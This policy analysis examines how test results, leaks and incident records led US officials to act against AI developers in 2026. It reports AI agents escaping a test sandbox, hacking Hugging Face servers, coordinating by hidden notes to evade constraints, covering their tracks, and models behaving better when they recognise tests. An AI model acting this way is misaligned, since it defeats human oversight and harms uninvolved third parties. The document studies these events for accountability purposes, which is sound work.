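On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a statement in which the company said it had shown the government what the model could do and was limiting the launch at the government's request. The administration cleared a wider launch in early July.

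OpenAI's own test results may have prompted the request, but nobody has published evidence that they did. An official had told Axios earlier in June that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. If officials were applying that policy, almost any strong result would have led to the same request. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's models, and Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

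The formal policy was supposed to be voluntary. Ten days before the order against Anthropic, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directed officials to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, with the director of the NSA deciding which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. Under the order's text, that section cannot be read as authority for compulsory licensing. The Commerce Department relied on export law instead, which let it impose a licence requirement without contradicting the order's wording.

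Officials finished the voluntary framework in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had still not published it. In early November, the White House cyber office declined to give key documents about the framework to a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Two days before the order against Anthropic, Hsiao's (2026) *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* said the administration had also reportedly told the government's AI evaluators to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities.

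Test results may therefore influence officials more than they did a year ago, while the public sees fewer of them. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether officials respond more strongly to stronger results, or whether they treat the same result from two companies alike.

### How withheld evidence changed METR's judgement

Twice in the autumn of 2026, METR reported how much its view of Anthropic depended on records the public could not see. On 20 October it published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, though mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such damage, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards.

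METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its risk report, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official who read only the public version would therefore have been too confident in the monitoring, even if every sentence in that version was true. The examples did not overturn METR's overall view of the risk, because that view depended mostly on what the models could not yet do. They would matter more for a later, more capable model, when monitoring might be the only safeguard.

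On 5 November METR published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had access to internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too. Although METR had checked records, everyone else has to trust METR for much of what supports the estimate.

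These are two judgements by one group of specialists about one company, and the same examples might not have persuaded a senator. The reviews are still useful to a committee because they establish that particular evidence exists. The committee could ask Anthropic for the withheld examples of its monitoring or the redacted data on research speed.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike the engineers who drove Volkswagen's diesels up the West Coast, AI evaluators face the problem that a model may notice it is in a test and behave better than it would elsewhere, even if nobody designed it to. In September 2025, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model misbehaved somewhat more often when researchers suppressed some of the internal activity associated with recognising a test.

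When models can recognise tests, good results lose more of their value as evidence than bad ones. Suppose a safe model passes a behaviour test 95 per cent of the time, while a dangerous one that does not recognise the test passes 30 per cent of the time. An official who starts at a 5 per cent chance of danger should drop to 1.6 per cent after a pass and rise to 42 per cent after a failure. Now suppose the dangerous model recognises the test 60 per cent of the time and always passes when it does, so that it passes 72 per cent of the time overall. A pass should then lower her estimate only to 3.8 per cent, which is almost no reassurance, but a failure should still raise it to 23 per cent. These figures are invented, but a leaked failure would be better evidence than a published pass under any similar assumptions.

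A company can reply that a model may also behave worse when it thinks it is being tested, because its actions seem to have no consequences. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, its testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic explained that a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet, where it broke into real systems. Bad behaviour in a test might therefore reflect a belief that the targets are fake. But this offers officials limited reassurance, because Claude held that belief while attacking real targets.

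### Where to draw the line

People who accept a result may still disagree about whether it is bad enough to act on. After the June order, Anthropic wrote that AI developers had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. It began drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to find.

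The proposal alone does not settle the case of Amazon's discovery. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak added almost nothing to existing tools, so it would score low on the first measure. But it would score high on the last, because three ordinary words are very easy to find. Whether the total looks alarming depends on the weights, and companies that want to release models have an interest in choosing weights that keep it low.

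Companies sometimes can't tell whether their own models pose a particular risk. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could misuse Mythos 5 in some ways that worried the company. An official who read a leaked copy of the tests behind that statement might be as uncertain as Anthropic was.

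### A leak that contradicts a public claim

AI companies publish many of their own alarming results, so leakers have less to add. Anthropic said publicly that Mythos-class models were dangerous before Amazon tested one. A leaked score showing that Mythos 5 is very good at hacking would have given officials little reason to change their beliefs, because the company had already warned them.

An evaluation result would give an official another reason to act if it contradicted something the company had said. On 12 June Anthropic stated that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone leaked an internal report from a week earlier describing one. The official would learn something new about the model. As with the imagined memo about a monitoring failure, she could also act on the contradiction itself, without working out how much harm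 the jailbreak could do.

Anthropic had said at launch that some jailbreaks were inevitable, so Amazon's report was not a contradiction of this kind. METR found something closer to one in November, when it reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the company had understated how much AI was accelerating its research. The mistake may have been honest, but an official could ask Anthropic what data it had in August without first deciding how dangerous the acceleration was.

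## Incident logs and internal emails after the 2026 agent break-ins

The break-in at Hugging Face is the fullest test so far of whether records about AI lead officials to act. Officials heard about it from Hugging Face, OpenAI, outside investigators and the press, mostly on known dates, so their actions can be compared with what they knew at the time. Their responses reached level 4, a lawsuit, within four months of OpenAI's first admission.

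### How the agents got out

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. The company had switched off some safeguards to see what its models could do without them. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI attributed most of what followed to a prototype it never meant to release, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents were not supposed to reach the internet, but they could use an internal service that supplied software. In May, during earlier training runs, agents had started leaving notes for one another on this service. From 8 July they exploited a flaw in the service to get online. They reasoned that Hugging Face might have material that would help them with the test, and found login credentials that its users had left exposed on the web. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers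 and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI's staff had seen several warning signs. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the notes as a message board and agents getting online without permission. On 27 June the staff on call traced a monitoring tool's alarm to the test but advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the service crashed, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The staff took the service offline, blocked the weaknesses they had found and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the agents were online again the next day.

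### Where the records came from

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI learned of its own role four days later. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs this discovery from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August. OpenAI's staff had asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

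Hugging Face's announcement made it harder for OpenAI to stay silent, as Dye's model would predict. After 16 July the public knew that somebody's AI agent had attacked Hugging Face, but not whose. But Hugging Face's records also helped OpenAI. Fortune (2026) noted that the company's technical account supported OpenAI's explanation that the agents were trying to pass a test and had no malicious aim.

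On 26 August OpenAI released its 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research released a 91-page analysis of the agents' behaviour. METR counted about 700 attackers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). People had previously assumed that one or two agents were responsible. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Senator Blumenthal (2026), citing METR, wrote that the agents had worried about getting caught and that some had planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys.

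OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This matches Blumenthal's description of the limit better than Casar's. Outsiders went on finding more evidence, including the posts on the German website. In September, the evaluator Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education site. OpenAI did not confirm this, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

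Most of the records about the break-in came from the victim, the company or investigators. The main leak was two employees' emails about monitoring, which The New York Times described on 29 September, two months after officials began acting.

### What officials did, by date

| Date in 2026 | Official act | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | Leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee ask OpenAI for a briefing | 2 |
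| 3 August | Fifteen state attorneys general write to OpenAI | 2 |
| 10 August | House Democrats send questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | 2 |
| Week of 24 August | Alabama's attorney general subpoenas OpenAI | 3 |
| 2 September | Casar tells Anthropic that its answers are insufficient | 2 |
| 8 and 9 September | Hawley opens an investigation; Blumenthal writes to OpenAI | 2 |
| 29 September | President Trump and AI executives sign a voluntary accord | 1 |
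| 30 September | California's attorney general subpoenas OpenAI | 3 |
| Mid-October | The FTC confirms that it has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic | 3 |
| 29 October | Twenty House Democrats write to OpenAI again | 2 |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 4 |

In August, a coalition of state attorneys general led by Brenna Bird of Iowa acted on a second-hand description of an OpenAI agent's behavior. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) calls for accountability as well as information. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* identifies the detail that alarmed them most, a Reuters report that an agent had left notes telling future agents how to "free themselves from OpenAI's internal constraints". The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, a request that would have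 done little harm if Reuters had been wrong. Officials can reasonably make such a request on weaker evidence than they would need for a lawsuit.

The House letter of 10 August, published by Rep. Casar's office (2026), has 29 signatories and asks 23 numbered questions, many with several parts, although the members did not yet have a detailed record. Its footnotes cite short statements by Hugging Face and OpenAI and two news stories, and the questions also draw on Reuters. The members asked OpenAI to release its logs. They asked how many times in the past year an agent had gone beyond its authorised limits, and whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned that such an incident might happen.

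Both questions became more important later. OpenAI's August reply omitted the two employees' warnings, so once the Times described the emails, the members could point to a direct question that the company had not fully answered. If the members had not asked it, OpenAI could have said that nobody had. An omission is less serious than a false answer, and whoever drafted the reply may not have known about the emails, but the members could ask again without first finding out whether that was so.

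The emails were only part of the reason for the letter of 29 October. Constantin quotes its opening, which is about OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. The letter asked 11 sets of questions, with answers due on 13 November, and the warnings were background to some of the questions. The strongest leaked documents in the case contributed to a level 2 response, from fewer members than had written in August.

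Blumenthal asked for a complete list of incidents on 9 September, quoting an unnamed OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while". The remark disclosed no record, but Blumenthal learned from it what to ask for. Neither he nor Casar could compel an answer. The total number of incidents became public only after OpenAI gave it to California's attorney general, whose office had subpoenaed the company.

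### The White House accord and the federal subpoenas

President Trump's response was the mildest of the autumn. On 25 September, after meeting President Xi of China and agreeing to share information on AI dangers, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Four days later he signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports the main terms, under which each company would adopt internal controls, have an outside auditor check them and set up a board committee to read the results.

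Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would watch over it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. But nobody can fine a company for breaking the accord itself, so it belongs at level 1.

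The accord could have more effect if a company breaks it. A business that publicly promises an independent audit and does not have one done may be deceiving its customers, which existing law forbids. The accord gives regulators another set of public promises to compare with any records they obtain. It is uncertain whether a court would treat such general wording as a promise to customers.

The FTC, which enforces the federal ban on deceptive practices, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The agency had started its investigation in the summer, so the leaked emails cannot have prompted it. Although the president had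 just praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", the subpoenas put both at level 3.

### What California can do with the records

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September and served his subpoena on the 30th, a day after the Times story. The emails probably did not prompt the subpoena, because he was already investigating and would have needed more than a day to prepare it. He sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November.

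California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws that were not written with AI in mind. One forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets the state stop a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a whole community shares. Neither requires Bonta to prove that AI could cause a catastrophe. Records can help him show what OpenAI knew, whether it could have foreseen the attack, and whether it kept its promises.

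A company that ignores a known danger is in a worse legal position than one that never saw it. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a nuisance judgment against three companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was harmful. OpenAI's own report contains similar evidence of knowledge, including the alarm of 27 June and the advice to let the run continue. Courts generally treat what employees learn in their jobs as the company's knowledge, even if senior management never hears of it. OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages. The two employees' emails could weaken that defence, because executives answered them. But the emails were about poor monitoring in general and do not prove that any executive knew agents were escaping.

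Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses. He points out that the company had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Even if such warnings are weak evidence of danger, they can be strong evidence of what the company believed, which makes it hard for OpenAI to claim that it had never considered the possibility of an attack by its agents.

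A company is most directly exposed to liability when it doesn't do what it told the public it does, since a misleading public statement can itself break the law on business practices. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments under robust monitoring. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), Bonta also alleges that the company did not set up the continuous monitoring required by its Preparedness Framework, its own plan for managing severe risks. House Democrats had raised a similar point in August. In February, OpenAI had released a model that it rated as high risk for cybersecurity without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the framework prescribed. It justified this by saying that the model could not act independently for long periods, though it admitted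 that it lacked robust tests for that ability.

### More than 80 incidents

The best-known fact in the complaint is that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), or about a third.

The number shows that the problem was not confined to one week, but it is little help in judging severity. An "incident" could be an attack on another company or an agent that opened a forbidden web page for a few seconds. OpenAI may have left some incidents out of its public statements because they were trivial. Bonta says the company refused to provide details that would let his staff check. The figure is reliable as a minimum because it is OpenAI's own admission and the company had no reason to exaggerate, but it is hard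 to interpret without a log.

The size of the penalty could depend heavily on whether a court counts incidents or people misled. Bonta wants up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be at most $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted 100,000 misled Californians (an invented figure), the total could reach $500 million. Evidence that OpenAI broke a promise to its users may therefore be worth far more to the state than evidence of another escape. Bonta also wants a court order requiring the company to change its practices, which could matter more than the money.

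He sued with few internal records. By his account, OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, so the case began mainly with what OpenAI had chosen to publish and what others had found. A lawsuit can also be a way to get records, because each side can demand documents from the other and a judge can punish a refusal. Robert Bilott obtained DuPont's records about PFOA this way, and this suit may produce the internal evidence it lacked at the start.

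To show why the matter is urgent, Bonta also quotes current and former OpenAI staff who saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. When he turns to the attack, he dismisses talk of "science fiction fantasies" and describes an ordinary business that ran a dangerous test carelessly. He uses the employees' concern to give the court a reason to care about the case, but bases his accusations on what the company had done and promised.

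Four non-profit groups had sued in the same court four days earlier, under the same business practices law. They had neither a subpoena nor a confidential admission. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names five developers and takes many of its facts from news stories, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. In 2006 Judge Kennelly dismissed a case about phone records that also relied on press reports. The non-profits are in a better position because OpenAI and other companies have admitted some of the conduct. If the judges treat the non-profits' case differently from the one filed four days later, the comparison will help show what official access to a company adds.

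### How OpenAI has answered

OpenAI had presented much of its defence before Bonta sued. In its August report it argued that it tests models with some safeguards off to learn what they can do and protect the public before release. The agents broke out through flaws nobody had known about. The break-in did not affect OpenAI's customers or products, and the prototype was never for sale. The company conceded that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

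The flaws were unknown, which is a good defence against the charge that OpenAI failed to repair them but a weaker one against the charge that it should have expected some kind of escape, because agents had already reached the internet in May. Critics of the 27 June decision have the benefit of hindsight, but that only partly excuses the decision, because staff knew about the alarm when they made it. Their judgement may still have been reasonable, since they could not know that agents would attack another company two weeks later.

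OpenAI says it has since tightened its test environments, restricted internet access and added monitoring. On 29 October, the day of the second House letter, it announced that its new monitors had flagged the Hugging Face breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay. The replay is encouraging but limited evidence, because the people who built the monitors already knew what the attack looked like. A better test came on 20 September, when an agent got round network restrictions to reach a public chatbot and OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes.

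Some of this evidence could also help the state. In August OpenAI wrote that safeguards it already used in its products would have classified the agents' behaviour as unsafe. Bonta could argue that the company had the means to detect the break-in and chose not to use them during tests. OpenAI could reply that a test of hacking ability is useless if a safeguard interrupts every attempt, though a monitor can raise an alarm without interrupting the test.

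*California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that on the day of the lawsuit, the company announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing. That would address one complaint in the letters, but it would not supply the missing records of past incidents.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI halted some of its training after the break-in, without an order from any official. On 25 July it stopped training and running the prototype and models derived from it. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in mid-August the company also paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. It delayed its next model, GPT-6 Astra, but released it on 3 September. Blumenthal objected that OpenAI itself described the new model as "less monitorable", so outsiders might find it harder to investigate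 the next incident.

OpenAI had evidently resumed some training by late September, because it then paused again. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in 北京商报 (Beijing Business Today), describes the terms OpenAI announced on 25 September. The company stopped training and evaluating its newest models and stopped letting them use tools, but ChatGPT and its other public services continued as normal. The immediate reason was the escape of 20 September. Hours before the announcement, OpenAI had disclosed that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites.

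OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". According to Headwaters Wire's summary of Bonta's complaint, the pause ended on 1 October, six days after it began. Four weeks later, twenty members of Congress asked the company to keep the pause in place. They may not have known that it had ended, or some restrictions may have continued after training resumed.

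Outsiders could not easily check a voluntary pause in model training, because the company decides what the pause covers and when it ends, and does not have to publish a record of either. Hugging Face could partly check OpenAI's incident disclosures against its own logs of the attack, but nobody outside OpenAI has an equivalent record of whether its computers are training a model.

### The event, the record and the contradiction

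Officials were reacting to the break-in itself, detailed records of it, and signs that OpenAI had not told them everything. These causes overlap, but the dates help separate them.

Officials acted on the event before most of the detail was available. Between 21 July and 25 August, they knew about it mainly from brief company statements, a conference talk and news reports. In that time, state and federal officials sent letters, and Alabama issued a subpoena about five weeks after OpenAI's admission. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, was already reporting the subpoena on the day the technical report came out. An admitted break-in with a named victim can therefore lead to legal compulsion without a leaked log.

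An incident cannot prompt an official response if outsiders do not know about it. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face, and an internal team observed unauthorised internet access at around the same time. No official responded, presumably because none knew. The July attack might also have stayed unknown to outsiders for longer if Hugging Face had not detected and announced it.

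The detailed record showed what OpenAI had known and when. Alabama could subpoena the company because something had gone wrong, but Bonta had to explain why OpenAI was at fault. The June alarm and July restart let him do that, as they had let Hawley accuse the company of specific failures in September. Bonta could probably have obtained similar facts eventually through a lawsuit or subpoena, so the record may only have let him make his case sooner. The record was also partly a result of official pressure. OpenAI published its report after members of Congress and fifteen states had demanded information, although the company said it wanted to share lessons with the industry.

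The contradiction is harder to assess because it emerged last, when several investigations were under way. The emails prompted new questions but no known subpoena or lawsuit of their own. Bonta used the gap between 27 incidents and more than 80 to argue that OpenAI had concealed the extent of the problem, though he might have sued over the Hugging Face attack alone. The contradiction seems to have influenced officials' accusations more than their decision to act.

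Expressed concern may also have contributed. Coxon resigned in the same month that Bonta announced his investigation, and as an elected attorney general, Bonta almost certainly noticed the reaction to the resignation. But Alabama's subpoena and the first rounds of letters came before the resignation, so it cannot explain them.

### Anthropic's incidents as a comparison

Anthropic disclosed similar failures that summer, and officials treated the company less severely. It began reviewing its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. In 141,006 runs, it found three incidents in which Claude models had reached real systems from what should have been a closed test. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

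Jung and Kwon described how bad news from elsewhere prompts a company to disclose more, and this effect seems to have occurred across companies here. OpenAI's admission gave Anthropic a reason to search. It also made Anthropic's findings easier to publish, because its three incidents looked small beside an attack by hundreds of agents. Meta also disclosed that one of its models had hacked a real system during testing.

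Anthropic had disclosed its own failures but still faced an inquiry from Casar, who wrote to it on the same day as he wrote to OpenAI. After reading its reply, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had released no logs and had not said whether anyone had warned it. He noted that the earliest incident dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic had assured him that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the behaviour, but he answered that nobody outside the company could test this without the logs. He also used OpenAI's technical report as a standard, asking Anthropic to match it.

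Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training, according to 北京商报. The FTC's subpoena took the official response to level 3. The government's June order against Anthropic was about a jailbreak and came before these disclosures. By early December no state or federal authority was known to have sued the company over its break-ins, though it is a defendant in the non-profits' case. The press had also reported further incidents by then, including a false tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder.

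Several differences could explain why only OpenAI faced a government lawsuit. OpenAI's agents did more damage, and a victim announced the attack before the company did. Its staff had seen an alarm and let the test continue. Bonta also knew the company well because he had reached an agreement with it over its conversion to a for-profit business, as KQED mentions in its account of the break-in. With only two companies to compare and so many differences between them, it is impossible to say how much coming forward helped Anthropic.

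How officials respond to these disclosures could affect which records they see in future. A company that reviews 141,006 test runs and publishes three failures opens itself to complaints from Congress, which a company that never looks may avoid because it has nothing to report. If officials treat both kinds of company the same way, companies have less reason to search carefully. A suit against OpenAI over undisclosed incidents would counter this by making it expensive to find failures and not disclose them, but it would have little effect on a company that had deliberately avoided finding any.

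## The limits of documents as a basis for decisions

Even when a company looks for its failures and records them, the records may never reach officials, or may mislead them. Officials can fix some of these problems, but no remedy works every time.

### Forged, altered and selected records

A document of doubtful origin can harm a claim more than having no document. In September 2004, CBS News broadcast memos suggesting that President George W. Bush had received special treatment in the National Guard. The network had only photocopies, so nobody could test the ink or paper, and twelve days later it admitted that it could not prove the memos were genuine. By then people were arguing about the memos' typefaces instead of Bush's service.

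A language model can write thousands of plausible log lines in minutes, which would make an AI company's log easier to forge. Forensic checks catch many forgeries. Most large email services attach a digital signature to outgoing messages, and changing one word of a signed message invalidates the signature. Checking the signature requires the original file, because a screenshot doesn't include it, but the original may expose whoever copied it. In 2017 The Intercept sent the government a copy of a leaked NSA report to confirm that it was genuine. Government investigators noticed creases in the copy, concluded that someone had printed the report, and found that six people had done so. One of them, Reality Winner, received a prison sentence of more than five years.

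AI agents may also tamper with the evidence. On 1 October 2026 the firm Asymmetric Security reported that OpenAI's agents had covered their tracks after getting into government websites without permission, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). A genuine log could therefore be incomplete even if no person deleted anything from it. Developers can store logs on a machine that their agents cannot reach, but they have to set this up before an incident.

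Even a complete and genuine page can mislead if someone picked it from a thousand. Officials can demand that a company preserve everything so they can request the surrounding pages later, but this protects only what still exists. At Google, many staff chats disappeared after 24 hours unless someone chose to keep them, and in 2023 Judge James Donato found that the company had failed to preserve chats for Epic Games' antitrust case. He told the jury it could assume that the missing chats would have hurt Google, which is close to the scepticism that Paul Milgrom's theory recommends. Officials who write to a company without going to court can't rely on a jury instruction like this.

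### Records that officials cannot read or cannot get

Few members of Congress could make sense of an agent's log, and in 1995 Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had explained technical questions to members for two decades. Officials can ask outside experts to interpret a log, but then they have to trust those experts, most of whom have ties to the industry. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites an analysis which found that the large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point taken money from big technology companies or worked for them. The paper also reports that five of the seventeen researchers who called for evidence-based AI policy in a 2024 article had industry positions that the article did not disclose; one was a vice president at Meta. An official can reduce the problem by asking two experts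 whose interests conflict.

Companies can also refuse to release a record by arguing that it contains trade secrets. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes courts that denied criminal defendants access to the source code of software that had produced evidence against them. A common compromise is to let regulators read the full record and give the public a redacted one. Casper and colleagues propose this for AI developers' safety documents. The public then has to trust the regulator's account, as it did when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June.

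Katyal sees whistleblowing as another way round secrecy. Since 2016, federal law has protected people from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law. This protection does not cover an engineer who reports that their company is doing something dangerous but legal.

A company can comply with only part of a subpoena, as California says OpenAI did. Investigators can then ask a judge to enforce it, but that takes time. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed Backpage, a classified advertising site that it suspected of helping sex traffickers. The chief executive refused to comply, and in March 2016 the Senate voted 96 to 0 to take him to court. A judge ordered him to hand over the documents that August. The subcommittee published its findings in January 2017, including evidence that the site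 had edited adverts before running them to remove words suggesting that a child was for sale. Congress passed a law against such sites the following year.

The documents were worth the wait, but it took fifteen months to get them into a public report, even with every voting senator in favour. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI released three new models in just over three months. A committee that began a similar dispute over an AI developer's logs might not get them until long after the company had replaced the model they came from.

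These defects are all real, but an official who finds one can usually do something about it, such as find the original email or ask a judge for the rest of the file. If she doubts a researcher's estimate that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, she can ask how the researcher reached it, but no judge can order anyone to produce the missing evidence.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

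On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the Hugging Face investigation, Korbak as the company's technical contact for METR. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

They had all expressed concern in public while they worked at OpenAI. On 10 September Balesni posted that AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill all humans. A day later Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. OpenAI is not known to have punished either of them for these posts at the time. Three weeks later it dismissed them, citing how they had handled information.

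Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports the reasons the researchers say they were given for their firing. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Wang's stated offence was opening an executive's email. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with two other whistleblower supporters, Koch (2026) reports that Balesni says he heard he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

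Korbak and colleagues answered each charge in their letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They wrote that Wang had access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, had asked the IT staff to remove that access, and reported the email within minutes of opening it by accident. They also wrote that Balesni removed sensitive details from his materials before sharing them, and that Korbak had tried to follow rules the company was still writing during the investigation. All three denied leaking information about the design of OpenAI's models to a news site, and wrote that the resulting article had undermined their own work.

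OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not connect the dismissals with METR. The Straits Times, however, reported that the alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

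Twenty House Democrats wrote a letter about the case on 29 October. According to Constantin, the letter says OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found auto-deleting Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the break-in. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Someone leaking secrets would turn on disappearing messages, but so would many people who work in security and have nothing to hide, so the setting is weak evidence of a leak. The setting also deleted messages that might have cleared the researchers. OpenAI could publish what its investigation found, though it may have legal reasons not to discuss former staff. A company that builds powerful models also has good reason to control what information gets out, since a rival or a foreign government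 could use it.

The case had a precedent in April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed two researchers for alleged leaking, according to Woo and Palazzolo in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said the leak was a brainstorming document about safety he had sent to three outside researchers for comments.

Expressing concern can also put an employee's job at risk. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026. Within the preceding weeks, she had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. But an employee who hands over a record gives the company a reason for dismissal that it can state openly, because almost every employment contract forbids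 sharing confidential material. A company that dismisses someone for an opinion looks intolerant, especially if it has boasted about its open culture.

Staff who leak documents risk dismissal, so an absence of leaks is only weak evidence that a developer's files contain nothing alarming. Suppose that staff at a dangerous developer have a 10 per cent chance of leaking a damning log in a given year, while a safe developer has no such log to leak. An official who initially puts the chance that a developer is dangerous at 5 per cent should lower her estimate only to 4.5 per cent after a year without a leak. If a few well-publicised dismissals cut the chance of a leak to 2 per cent, she should lower it only to 4.9 per cent.

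### What whistleblower law would protect

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Chuck Grassley introduced in Congress, would go further in most respects.

| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, former employees and independent contractors |
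| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | A poor response to a substantial and specific danger, a breach of federal law, or a security flaw that could let someone steal the technology |
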